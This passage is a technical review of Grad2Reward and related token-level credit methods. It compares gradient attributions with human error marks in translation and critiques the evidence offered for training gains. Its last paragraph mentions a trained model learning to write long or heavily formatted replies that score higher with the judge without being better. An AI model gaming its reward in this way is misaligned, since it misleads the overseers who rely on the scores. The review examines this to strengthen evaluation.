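| IST-Unbabel, with labels | From translators' corrections | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.34 |
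| IST-Unbabel, without labels | None | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.37 |
| HeyTUDa | None | 0.66 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.18 |
| Random | None | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.17 |

IST-Unbabel's results without word labels are encouraging, because a model that had learned only to rate whole sentences could be used to locate about two thirds of the wrong words in the Romanian–English translations. Word labels helped considerably on the two language pairs with training data, and less on the two without.

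HeyTUDa's results are more worrying for Grad2Reward. On Romanian–English, its sentence scores had a 0.90 correlation with people's ratings, the same as IST-Unbabel's, but its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.88 for IST-Unbabel. So a model can score whole sentences accurately while an attribution method locates few of the errors. HeyTUDa's entry combined several gradient methods, and Fomicheva and colleagues suggest it did poorly because it computed gradients at the embedding layer, as Grad2Reward does. But the two teams used different models as well as different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

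Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, made a cleaner comparison by applying many methods to one model. These are their results for the translated words on the Romanian–English validation set:

| Method | AUC | Recall@K |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × norm | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × attention output | 0.76 | 0.56 |
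| Gradient × hidden states | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The best-performing method multiplies each attention weight by the norm (length) of the vector that the token passes on, so an attention sink that passes on almost nothing scores close to zero.

However, the attention results depend on choosing the right attention head. Treviso and colleagues chose among the model's 384 heads by checking which ones agreed with the word labels. The best head in layer 18 had an AUC of 0.79, while averaging the heads within a layer gave AUCs from 0.48 to 0.74. The choice seems to have carried over to new sentences, since the official results were also good. But anyone who wanted to use attention this way with a judge would first need a collection of replies with marked errors.

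Leave-one-out masks one word, runs the model again and records how the score changes, so it directly measures how much the score depended on that word. It still agreed with people much less than attention did. One likely reason is that masking "weeks" doesn't correct the translation, so the quality score may hardly improve. Padding tokens cause the same problem with planted errors.

### Which layer to attribute

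Each layer of a network produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, attributed quality scores to the hidden states of a 12-layer model and compared the layers. Attributions to layers 9 to 11 matched the marked errors best. The table shows results for integrated gradients at layer 10, on translations rated below 70 out of 100. "Top word wrong" is the share of sentences in which the highest-scoring word was an error.

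| | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AUC, model trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Top word wrong, integrated gradients | 84% | 72% | 91% |
| Top word wrong, model trained on word labels | 88% | 89% | 96% |
| Top word wrong, random | 36% | 38% | 62% |

So the highest score was fairly reliable for Romanian, but the rest of the ranking was much worse than the trained model's. The word labels came from corrections by professional translators, who sometimes change a correct word to fit a correction elsewhere, so some of the words labeled as errors were correct.

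Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras are only partly right that attribution to the embeddings can hardly succeed at this task. They argue that a word is a mistranslation only in relation to the source, as "weeks" is wrong only because the German has "Tagen" ("days"). The embedding of "weeks" is the same in every sentence, but it is multiplied by a gradient that passes through the whole network and depends on all the other words. Scores at the embedding layer can therefore reflect context, though the poor results in the shared task suggest that they don't do so well enough.

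Moving to a later layer makes the scores less direct evidence about individual words. By layer 10, the hidden state at "weeks" also contains information from "three" and from the German sentence, so a high score there means that the model used something stored at that position, which may not be the word "weeks" itself. This matters for training because the reward has to go to the word that the writer chose.

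They also found that the words with the highest attributions were rare in the translation system's training data when the model predicted low quality, and were the most common words when it predicted high quality. Grad2Reward traces only True verdicts, and a text that fully deserves its True verdict may contain no errors to compare the scores with. A method's success at finding errors in bad texts is therefore weak evidence that it can find which words make a text good.

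### Gradients in newer translation metrics

COMET and UniTE are neural metrics that rate a translation by comparing it with a human reference translation and usually with the original sentence too. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) attributed the metrics' scores to words and compared the results with errors that experts had marked in translations of news articles and TED talks. The table gives AUC and Recall@K, averaged over three language pairs. The UniTE figures are for the version that receives both the original and the reference.

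| Method | UniTE | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.25 |
| Attention | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 0.27 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.69 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.30 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.35 |

The length of the gradient at the word embeddings was the weakest method on average for both metrics, although Bastings and colleagues had found it nearly perfect at locating planted cues in BERT. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that one kind of test shouldn't be used in place of the other, because a method that reliably finds what influenced a model's output can still be poor at finding what people object to.

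The method in the last row compares the embedding of each translated word with those of the words in the reference, and treats words without a close match as likely errors. It uses COMET's internal representations but not its quality score, so it can't explain that score. It still agreed with the experts better than any other method did for COMET.

Rei and colleagues also planted serious errors, such as wrong numbers and reversed negations, in 2,610 translations. The attributions located these more easily than the mostly minor errors that experts had marked, and Recall@K was up to nearly 30% higher. For COMET, the best attribution method had trouble finding errors in negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of COMET, citing earlier studies which found that COMET penalizes such errors too little. Without those studies, a weakness of the attribution method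 would have explained the result equally well.

### Training a model to mark errors

Attribution was attractive partly because word labels were scarce. Once enough were available, a model could learn to mark errors directly. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, built such a model because a single score doesn't show which words are wrong, and large metrics are hard to interpret. One output of xCOMET rates the sentence, and another labels each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Training minimises

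*L* = (1 − *λ*) *L*<sub>sentence</sub> + *λ* *L*<sub>word</sub>,

where the two terms measure the errors in the rating and in the labels. The model first learned from about a million sentence ratings alone. *λ* was then raised to 0.98 while the model learned to label words, and lowered to 0.055 at the end so that the ratings stayed accurate.

The labels also yield a quality score of their own:

score = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / 25,

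with a minimum of 0. If "nurse" and "weeks" were both major errors, the score would be 0.6.

These scores correlated with the model's direct ratings at 0.77 to 0.82. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the labels can therefore help people understand the ratings. But the two outputs are separate calculations on a shared network, so a marked word is a prediction about the translation and not a record of what lowered the direct rating. (xCOMET's final score does include the score from the labels, with a weight of 2/9.)

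Even with this training, matching people's marks was difficult. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of a system's marks that are correct, with recall, the share of the true marks that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The larger version of xCOMET scored 0.28 at the character level. It did far better on planted errors, marking some error in at least 83% of the altered translations for every type of error.

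Later work has mostly continued in this direction, and none of the systems described here needs to attribute a score to words. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a language model to write out each error with its severity, and the model was competitive with xCOMET. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, trained detectors on labels that a language model had generated. They located errors better than detectors trained on people's annotations, which the paper describes as prone to inconsistency. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) comes closest to judging by criteria, since a language model marks errors using a rubric written for that translation.

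### From translation scores to verdicts

The translation models learned to predict graded quality ratings, which any error can lower, whereas a judge's True-or-False criterion usually covers a single requirement. A judge that checks whether a reply advises seeing a doctor should ignore a wrong dose of paracetamol, but an annotator looking for errors would mark it. For a fair comparison, annotators would need to mark only the words relevant to the criterion.

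The texts in the shared task were also short. The Estonian–English translations averaged about 20 tokens, whereas a judged reply may have several hundred, so many more tokens could get misleading scores.

Most of the models were also trained on human ratings of translations, while a judge usually works from a prompt. They were built on networks that read in both directions, so they lack the one-way reading order that, in most judges, favours the start and end of a text.

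The translation results probably overstate how well gradient scores from a small prompted judge would match the errors people marked. Attribution was easier in translation because the texts were short, the models were specialised, and there was an original sentence to check against. Even so, gradients at the embedding layer did poorly.

### How well people agree with one another

All these comparisons treat people's marks as the right answer, but people often mark different words. Suppose one annotator marks only "weeks" and another marks "nurse" and "three weeks". If any overlap counts as a match, the first annotator, scored against the second, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. If we count characters instead, the first annotator marked 5 of the 16 that the second did, so recall falls to 0.31 and F1 to 0.48.

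Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured this agreement on data from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and tested four language models on the same task. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, did something similar for one-sentence descriptions of hotels, in which crowd workers marked claims that the hotel's full description didn't support. The table gives F1, with any overlap counting as a match:

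| Texts | Between people | Between people and language models |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 translations | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| WMT 2025 translations | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hotels, longer source descriptions | 0.34 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Hotels, shorter source descriptions | 0.28 | 0.20–0.29 |

When the hotel annotators also had to agree on the type of error, F1 fell to 0.20 for the longer descriptions and 0.11 for the shorter ones. Their marks were a weak standard, since only 24% of these workers passed the attention checks, and in-house experts who reviewed a sample of the marks found no error in slightly over half. The translation annotators agreed better, but still not well. In the 2021 shared task, their agreement on the translated words was 0.45 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

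An attribution with an F1 of 0.4 against one annotator may therefore be doing nearly as well as a second annotator would. An attribution can also be penalised for finding real errors that the annotator missed. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional translators re-examine English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and marked 4.66 errors, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors in the original annotation. A second group followed nearly the original procedure but had stronger language qualifications and took about 2.5 minutes per passage. They marked 3.34 errors, so most of the increase came from the people and the time they took, not from new instructions.

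Suppose a passage has four real errors and an annotator marks only one. An attribution that ranks one of the other three highest gets a Recall@K of 0, the same score it would get for ranking a full stop highest.

### Labels for whole texts

People's labels for whole texts take less work to collect and could avoid these disagreements, but they may not follow from the quality of the parts. Many summarisation benchmarks define a good summary as one in which the source supports every sentence. (They call such a summary faithful, in a different sense from the faithfulness of an attribution.) By this rule, a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three should fail. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people's labels follow this rule.

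Five language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged each sentence of each summary as supported (1) or unsupported (0). Each summary then got two scores from each model, the minimum and the mean of its sentence judgements. The minimum applies the strict rule, so judgements of 1, 1 and 0 give 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same judgements give 0.67. If people applied the strict rule and the models were accurate enough, people's labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

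| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Passed summaries with a sentence faulted by each judge | Faulted sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.14–0.39 | 0.26–0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.07–0.19 | 0.17–0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.20–0.39 | 0.21–0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
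| DiverSumm | 0.15–0.46 | 0.28–0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |

The last column comes from a manual check of up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had passed but all five judges had found fault with. The check covered only sentences that every judge had called unsupported.

The evidence is strong for HaluEval and fairly strong for AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, the differences are mostly within the margin of error. A judge's mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely and the mean only slightly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou checked the judges against their own labels for 100 summaries and found error rates too low to produce this pattern. Their calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes on different sentences are independent, which may not be true. More than half of the sentences they checked from AggreFact-Other were fragments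 or otherwise unclear. Some of the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, were leftover text from web pages, which annotators may have ignored on purpose.

Even so, the manual check shows that people pass some summaries that contain unsupported sentences. Suppose a judge also passes such a summary, and an attribution shows that the unsupported sentence lowered the margin. The attribution then reveals a real fault that the label for the whole text doesn't record.

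### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Agreement with people's marks measures plausibility. It would be evidence about the judge only if we knew that the judge reacts to the same errors as people, which is one of the open questions. A method can also match the marks by detecting errors on its own, as the comparison with the reference did for COMET.

A mismatch is just as ambiguous. If an attribution ranks "three" first and the annotators marked only "weeks", there are at least four possible explanations:

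- **The attribution is wrong about the model.** The quality score hardly depends on "three".
- **The model relied on something that people wouldn't.** In the WMT data that Almaghout and colleagues used, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People consistently gave these a score of zero. The language models gave them high scores, although the prompt told them to give zero for the wrong variety. A faithful attribution of those high scores couldn't match the people's marks.
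- **The annotators missed an error.** This is common when they work quickly.
- **The error has no single correct position.** One person may mark "weeks" and another "three weeks", and an omission has no position in the translation at all.

To test the first explanation, one can replace "three" with other numbers and run the model again. If the score changes a lot, the disagreement is between the model and the annotators, and someone has to re-examine the translation to settle it.

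Highlighting a word could bias experts who are asked whether it is wrong. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing annotations that included some artificial marks on text where no earlier annotator had seen an error. The median rater left 9% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 14% for English–German, and one rater left 79%. A fairer check would mix the attribution's highlights with random ones and compare how often experts accept each kind.

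## Whether gains in training show that the scores are right

A model can improve when trained on these scores even if they are wrong about which words affected the judge's verdict, so the main evidence for the attributions, that training on them works, doesn't show that they are right. Moving credit between words also changes how uneven the rewards are, which positions in a reply get most of them, and how strongly the model learns from good and bad replies. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

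### Grad2Reward's results

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on four benchmarks. HealthBench and RaR-Medicine contain medical questions, and ResearchQA and RaR-Science contain academic ones. They compared Grad2Reward with ordinary GRPO and with RuscaRL, which also gives one reward per reply but uses the criteria to guide what the model tries during training. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then graded the answers to 500 test questions per benchmark:

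| Model | Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| | RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| | Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 46.2 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 41.1 |
| | RuscaRL | 47.4 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 41.4 |
| | Grad2Reward | 49.4 | 49.8 | 63.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
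| | RuscaRL | 48.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
| | Grad2Reward | 51.1 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |

A second grader, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct, gave similar results. Over both graders, Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points, and RuscaRL in 20. On the two medical benchmarks, it reached GRPO's scores in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. (Each step takes more computation, because the program runs a backward pass through the judge for every criterion that a reply meets.)

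The table has no margins of error, but a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be luck. The cause of the gain is less clear. The paper reports no deletion test, so it doesn't measure whether the highly scored words affected the judge's verdict. It also reports no run with random weights, which would show whether any uneven division of the reward helps.

Another result suggests that the exact scores may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues replaced the smallest model's judge, a copy of that model, with Qwen3-30B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The average over the four benchmarks rose only from 44.6 to 45.3. A much larger judge should give better verdicts and probably different attributions. Either the small judge's scores were already almost as useful as the larger judge's, or training isn't very sensitive to which words the scores pick out.

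Both graders are also language models, so the main results measure judges' approval. The paper includes one test with known answers, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Grad2Reward scored 26.1% and GRPO 24.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better factual accuracy, but the difference is only about three answers.

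Grad2Reward also adapts its method to mathematics by attributing the score of a reward model that rates whole solutions. On five of six benchmarks, the adapted method matched or beat three methods that rate single steps. The comparison doesn't include training on the same reward model's score without attribution, so it can't show what the attribution added.

### A mislabelled baseline

Zhang and colleagues also compared gradient × embedding with two simpler formulas that use only the size of the gradient. Their table has a row labelled "Vanilla-GRPO", but its four scores are those of the untrained model in the main results. The table below restores the real GRPO scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

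| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labelled "Vanilla-GRPO") | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GRPO, from the main results | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Sum of the gradient's absolute values | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient × embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

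All three formulas seem far better than GRPO when the mislabelled row is used, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that token-level rewards from gradients provide a richer signal than one reward per reply. But with the real scores, the two simpler formulas do about as well as GRPO on average, beating it on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA and losing to it on HealthBench and RaR-Science.

In the corrected table, gradient × embedding is still almost three points ahead. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of scores matters, since the three runs differed only in the formula. However, the formulas may produce scores on different scales, and softmax turns scores on a larger scale into more unequal shares. If gradient sizes varied little within a reply, the two simpler formulas would have given every token nearly the same reward. The table would then show that unequal shares worked better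 than nearly equal ones, but not that gradient × embedding had found the right words.

### What position does to the credit

Grad2Reward adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the reply, so a token's position affects its credit even when the attribution treats all tokens alike. Suppose that "See a doctor." earns a reward of 1 and each of its four tokens gets an equal share of 0.25. The sums are then 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the group contains one other reply of four tokens, the credits after standardising are:

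| Replies and method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reply earns 0: GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other reply earns 0: equal shares, summed | 1.86 | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
| Other reply also earns 1: GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reply also earns 1: equal shares, summed | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

In the second row, training lowers the probability of the last token of a successful reply. In the last row, both replies are equally good, so GRPO provides no training signal, but the summed shares still raise the probability of early tokens and lower that of late ones.

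Summing can also favour longer replies. Suppose two replies have the same first 100 tokens and each earns a reward of 1. The first ends there, with an end marker as token 101, and the second continues to token 400. With equal shares, the sum from token 101 to the end is 1/101, or about 0.01, for the first reply and 300/400, or 0.75, for the second. The sums average about 0.5 across all tokens in both replies, so training discourages stopping and encourages continuing, although the longer reply is no better. GRPO would treat the two replies alike.

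In reinforcement learning, it is normally harmless to add up only the rewards that come after an action, because later actions can't change earlier rewards. This assumption fails in Grad2Reward, where each additional token reduces the earlier tokens' shares of the reward.

The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because real shares aren't equal and the paper doesn't report the lengths of replies. In its one sample, about malaria tablets, the Grad2Reward answer is about twice as long as the baseline's. A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, but it can also contain more mistakes. For example, the Grad2Reward answer says that chloroquine doesn't work against one of the two main malaria parasites, then that it works against most strains.

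A run with equal shares would isolate the effect of position. Chan and colleagues mention earlier work that spread a reward evenly over a whole sequence, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run. The two simpler gradient formulas used the same sums and did no better than GRPO on average, which is some evidence that position alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Random and inverted weights

Li and colleagues used a stronger design for OAR, which weights the tokens of a mathematical solution by their effect on the writer's own final answer. They included a run in which each token got a random weight between 0 and 1. The table gives average accuracy over their mathematics benchmarks:

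| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy (the writer's uncertainty) | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G (gradient) | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P (replaces each token) | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

Random weights did no better than GRPO on any of the three models, so unequal credit alone doesn't explain OAR's gain. The ranking of OAR-P, OAR-G and entropy by training results is also informative, because it matches their ranking when Li and colleagues tested how well each found tokens whose replacement changed the final answer.

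The same pattern held across three ways for OAR to measure the final answer. The version that found the most such tokens had the highest accuracy after training, 78.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, and the version that found the fewest had the lowest, 77.3%. If scores that do better on an independent test also lead to better training results, the gain is much more likely to depend on what the scores identify. But these differences are small, and with only three versions the two rankings could match by chance.

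The random weights also had a lower average than OAR's (0.5 rather than 1) and may have been less concentrated on a few tokens. Shuffling OAR's own weights within each solution would have kept both the average and the concentration the same. Weighting tokens by entropy, which doesn't measure any effect on the answer, also achieved between a quarter and a little over half of OAR-P's gain.

The rule that turns scores into weights can matter more than the scores. OAR reduces the weight of tokens that score below a threshold and increases the weight of those above it. On MATH500, where GRPO reached 75.8%, OAR-G reached 78.1% with a threshold of 0.3 but 74.2% with a threshold of 0.7. When the rule only increased weights, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 61.3%. A poor training result is therefore not good evidence that the scores are unfaithful.

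In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace a calculation or sentence in a solution with padding tokens, measure how far the probability of the final answer falls, and give more weight in training to text with a larger effect. As a control, they add an inverted run that gives more weight to text with a smaller effect. If the measured effects were irrelevant, both runs should do equally well. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs. The equal-weight results come from DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

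| Model | Measured weights | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The measured weights did best and the inverted weights worst on all three models, as one would expect if the measurements identified useful text. But the measured weights beat equal weights by only 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. There was no consistent gain on programming problems. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that this is because correct code depends on many parts at once, whereas a mathematical answer often depends on a few calculations. If so, a medical reply with several criteria may be more like code.

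The measured weights were also high for some filler. In one solution, the opening sentence about breaking the problem down step by step had almost four times the effect of the final calculation. So weights can improve training without being right about every part of a text. These weights came from replacing text, not from gradients, and they measured the effect on the writer's own answer. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of weighting text by its effect more than it supports Grad2Reward.

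### Gains from weighting wrong answers

GRAIL, which uses gradients and also explains the writer's own answer, had larger gains. Pala and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.6 to 4.3 points over GRPO. For two of the models, they also varied which answers got token weights, and they reran OAR-G:

| Answers with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
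|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct answers only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| All answers | 58.15 | 58.79 |
| Wrong answers only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| OAR-G | 57.39 | 55.75 |

Weighting only the wrong answers worked best, and the main results for these two models use that version. Weighting all answers reduces the gain on Qwen3-8B from 4.3 points to 1.1. If Pala and colleagues chose that version because it scored best on these benchmarks, the main results somewhat overstate the gain.

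They conclude that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding the steps that make a solution correct. That would limit its relevance to Grad2Reward, which only traces True verdicts and so mostly rewards words in replies that met a criterion. But the result may have a simpler cause, which is that GRAIL gives the tokens of the final answer the maximum weight of 5, whatever the gradient. When GRAIL is applied only to wrong answers, this rule penalises a wrong final answer five times as strongly as before, while correct answers keep their ordinary credit. A run that used only this rule, with a weight of 1 everywhere else, would show how much the gradient scores add.

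According to a statistical test in the paper, gains this consistent would have about a one in 77 million chance of occurring if GRAIL had no effect. The test treats the scores as 30 independent pairs, from five models on six benchmarks. However, each model's six scores come from the same training run, and a lucky run could raise them all. If each model is counted once, five gains out of five would happen by chance one time in 32. Some benchmarks are also small. Qwen3-8B's largest gain was on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Ten more correct answers out of 90 attempts there account for over 40% of the model's average gain.

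In the rerun, OAR-G beat GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B but scored 2.0 points below it on Qwen3-8B, although Li and colleagues had found gains on all three of their models. The settings may not have suited the new models, or results may vary this much between training runs, in which case a single gain of two or three points is weak evidence for any method.

Pala and colleagues also computed the scores at different depths of the network. Training with scores from the input embeddings gave an accuracy of 58.15, while training with scores from the second-to-last layer gave 53.41, which was lower than GRPO's accuracy. In the translation studies, by contrast, scores from later layers matched people's marks better. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the scores that best match people's marks evidently aren't always the best for training.

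### P2T and the missing sign

Wu and colleagues found gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points over GRPO on mathematics when they added P2T's token rewards. P2T also reached GRPO's best accuracy in three to four times fewer steps. The comparison gives P2T an advantage, however, because GRPO learns only whether the final answer is right, while P2T also uses a trained reward model that rates every step. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues separated the two contributions:

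| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.0 |
| With a rating for each step | 50.6 |
| With signed token scores as well | 52.6 |
| With the size of the token scores instead | 53.8 |

The step ratings account for 2.6 points of the gain and the token scores for another 3.2. P2T doesn't add up rewards from later tokens, so such sums don't complicate its results as they do Grad2Reward's.

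The token scores help a surprising amount, given that they hardly change the rewards. A token with 2% of a step's total influence gets only 1.01 times the step's rating. When Wu and colleagues halved or doubled this extra amount, accuracy stayed between 53.2 and 53.8. If the gain depends on giving the right words more reward, accuracy should probably vary more with the size of the extra reward. A run with shuffled scores would show whether it matters which words get the extra reward, but the paper doesn't include one.

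Discarding the sign of each score improved accuracy from 52.6 to 53.8, although a correct sign should be useful. This is consistent with a gradient whose size can show which words the rating is sensitive to, but whose sign is often wrong for a change as large as replacing a word.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance between positive and negative scores, which is also possible. Suppose a good step has a rating of 1, and its four words have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the influence. If all but the last have negative scores, the signed version changes the words' rewards by −0.20, −0.15, −0.10 and +0.05, so the step loses 0.4 in total although it was good. Giving the words random signs in the same proportions would help separate the two explanations. If random signs worked as well as the measured ones, the measured signs would contain no useful information.

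In Grad2Reward, gradient × embedding, which keeps the sign, beat the two formulas that use only the gradient's size. This may be because it keeps the sign, but those formulas also leave out the embedding. Using the absolute value of gradient × embedding would test the effect of the sign alone, but nobody has tried this in Grad2Reward.

### Gains without explaining a verdict

Similar gains are possible without attributing a verdict. *CoRT*, from July 2026, also trains models on replies that a judge checks against criteria. It computes the probability that the writer gives each token of a finished reply, once with the criteria in the prompt and once without them. Suppose "doctor" has a probability of 0.6 with the criteria and 0.3 without them, while "a" has 0.9 both times. The criteria then affected the choice of "doctor" but not of "a". *CoRT* uses these differences, within limits, to divide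 the reply's credit among its tokens. Accuracy was 4.4 points higher on average than with GRPO using the same judge rewards.

*CoRT*'s calculation doesn't use the judge's internals, so its scores can't faithfully explain the judge's verdict. They measure what the writer responded to. *CoRT* did about as well as methods that train a separate model to score tokens. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes one such method, which trains the model to predict which tokens are relevant to each criterion. The tasks and models differ from Grad2Reward's, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but training can produce a gain of several points without a correct explanation of the verdict.

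Almost the opposite weighting can also help. He and colleagues found that the tokens most sensitive to praise or condemnation of a solution were often words such as "Therefore", so they gave the most sensitive tokens less credit in training and the rest correspondingly more. This also beat GRPO. The result doesn't contradict GRAIL's, because sensitivity to a statement about the outcome isn't the same as influence on a final answer. But if a gain can follow either more or less credit for sensitive tokens, the gain alone can't confirm either account of which tokens matter.

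Faster training is even weaker evidence that the scores are right. Cao and colleagues cite an older result on reward shaping, in which a program rates the unfinished text after every token and rewards the token by the change in rating. If all finished texts get the same final rating, these extra rewards add up to the same total for every reply to a prompt. They can therefore speed up learning without changing which replies are best, however the program rates unfinished text. A rating that rises whenever the text mentions a doctor might speed up training on the fever criterion, regardless of what the judge reacts to.

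### Controls that would make a gain count

A training gain is evidence for faithfulness only to the extent that unfaithful scores would not have produced it. For Grad2Reward, the following runs would use the same verdicts, total rewards and training settings, and replace only the token scores:

| Scores used in the control run | What a similar gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, summed in the same way | Position or length caused the gain. |
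| The real shares, shuffled within each reply | Any equally uneven division would have worked. |
| The average share for each position over many replies | The peaks at the edges were enough. |
| Inverted scores | It doesn't matter whether the scores are high or low for the right words. |
| The judge's scores for a different criterion | The scores mark generally prominent words, not those behind this verdict. |
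| Equal shares for the words that the reply shares with the criterion | The gain needed no information from inside the judge. |

The last two controls matter most for a judge. In the fever reply, the scores for a criterion about drinking fluids should be a poor guide to the words about seeing a doctor. If a program that only looks for shared words did as well as Grad2Reward, the gain would show that the reward had gone to relevant words, but not that those words had affected the judge's verdict.

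Each run would need repeating with several random seeds, and each kind of score would need the same effort in tuning settings such as the temperature. Otherwise a two-point difference might reflect luck or unequal tuning.

Beating all these controls would show only that the scores are useful for training. They could still be unfaithful, for example if they mark the words a physician would choose when the judge reacted to bullet points. Faithfulness needs a separate test, which would replace words in the same replies and record how the same judge's margin changes. With five or six attribution methods of varying quality, one could then check whether the methods that best predict those changes also train the best models. Li and colleagues came closest to this design, but they used the writer's answer in place of a verdict.

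*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang from Grad2Reward's), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, similarly recommends that papers state exactly what quantity their credit is meant to measure, what evidence supports it and what test could refute it. The survey treats judges' scores as proxies until someone has checked them against the effects of actual changes. For Grad2Reward, the quantity would be the change in the log-probability of True when zeros replace a token's embedding, and rerunning the judge a few hundred times would be enough to test it.

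The final grading also needs a control. If the judge used in training and the model that grades the results both favour long or heavily formatted replies, a model that learns to write such replies will score higher without giving better advice. Physicians could detect this by comparing the replies without knowing how each model was trained, particularly if the replies were of similar length.
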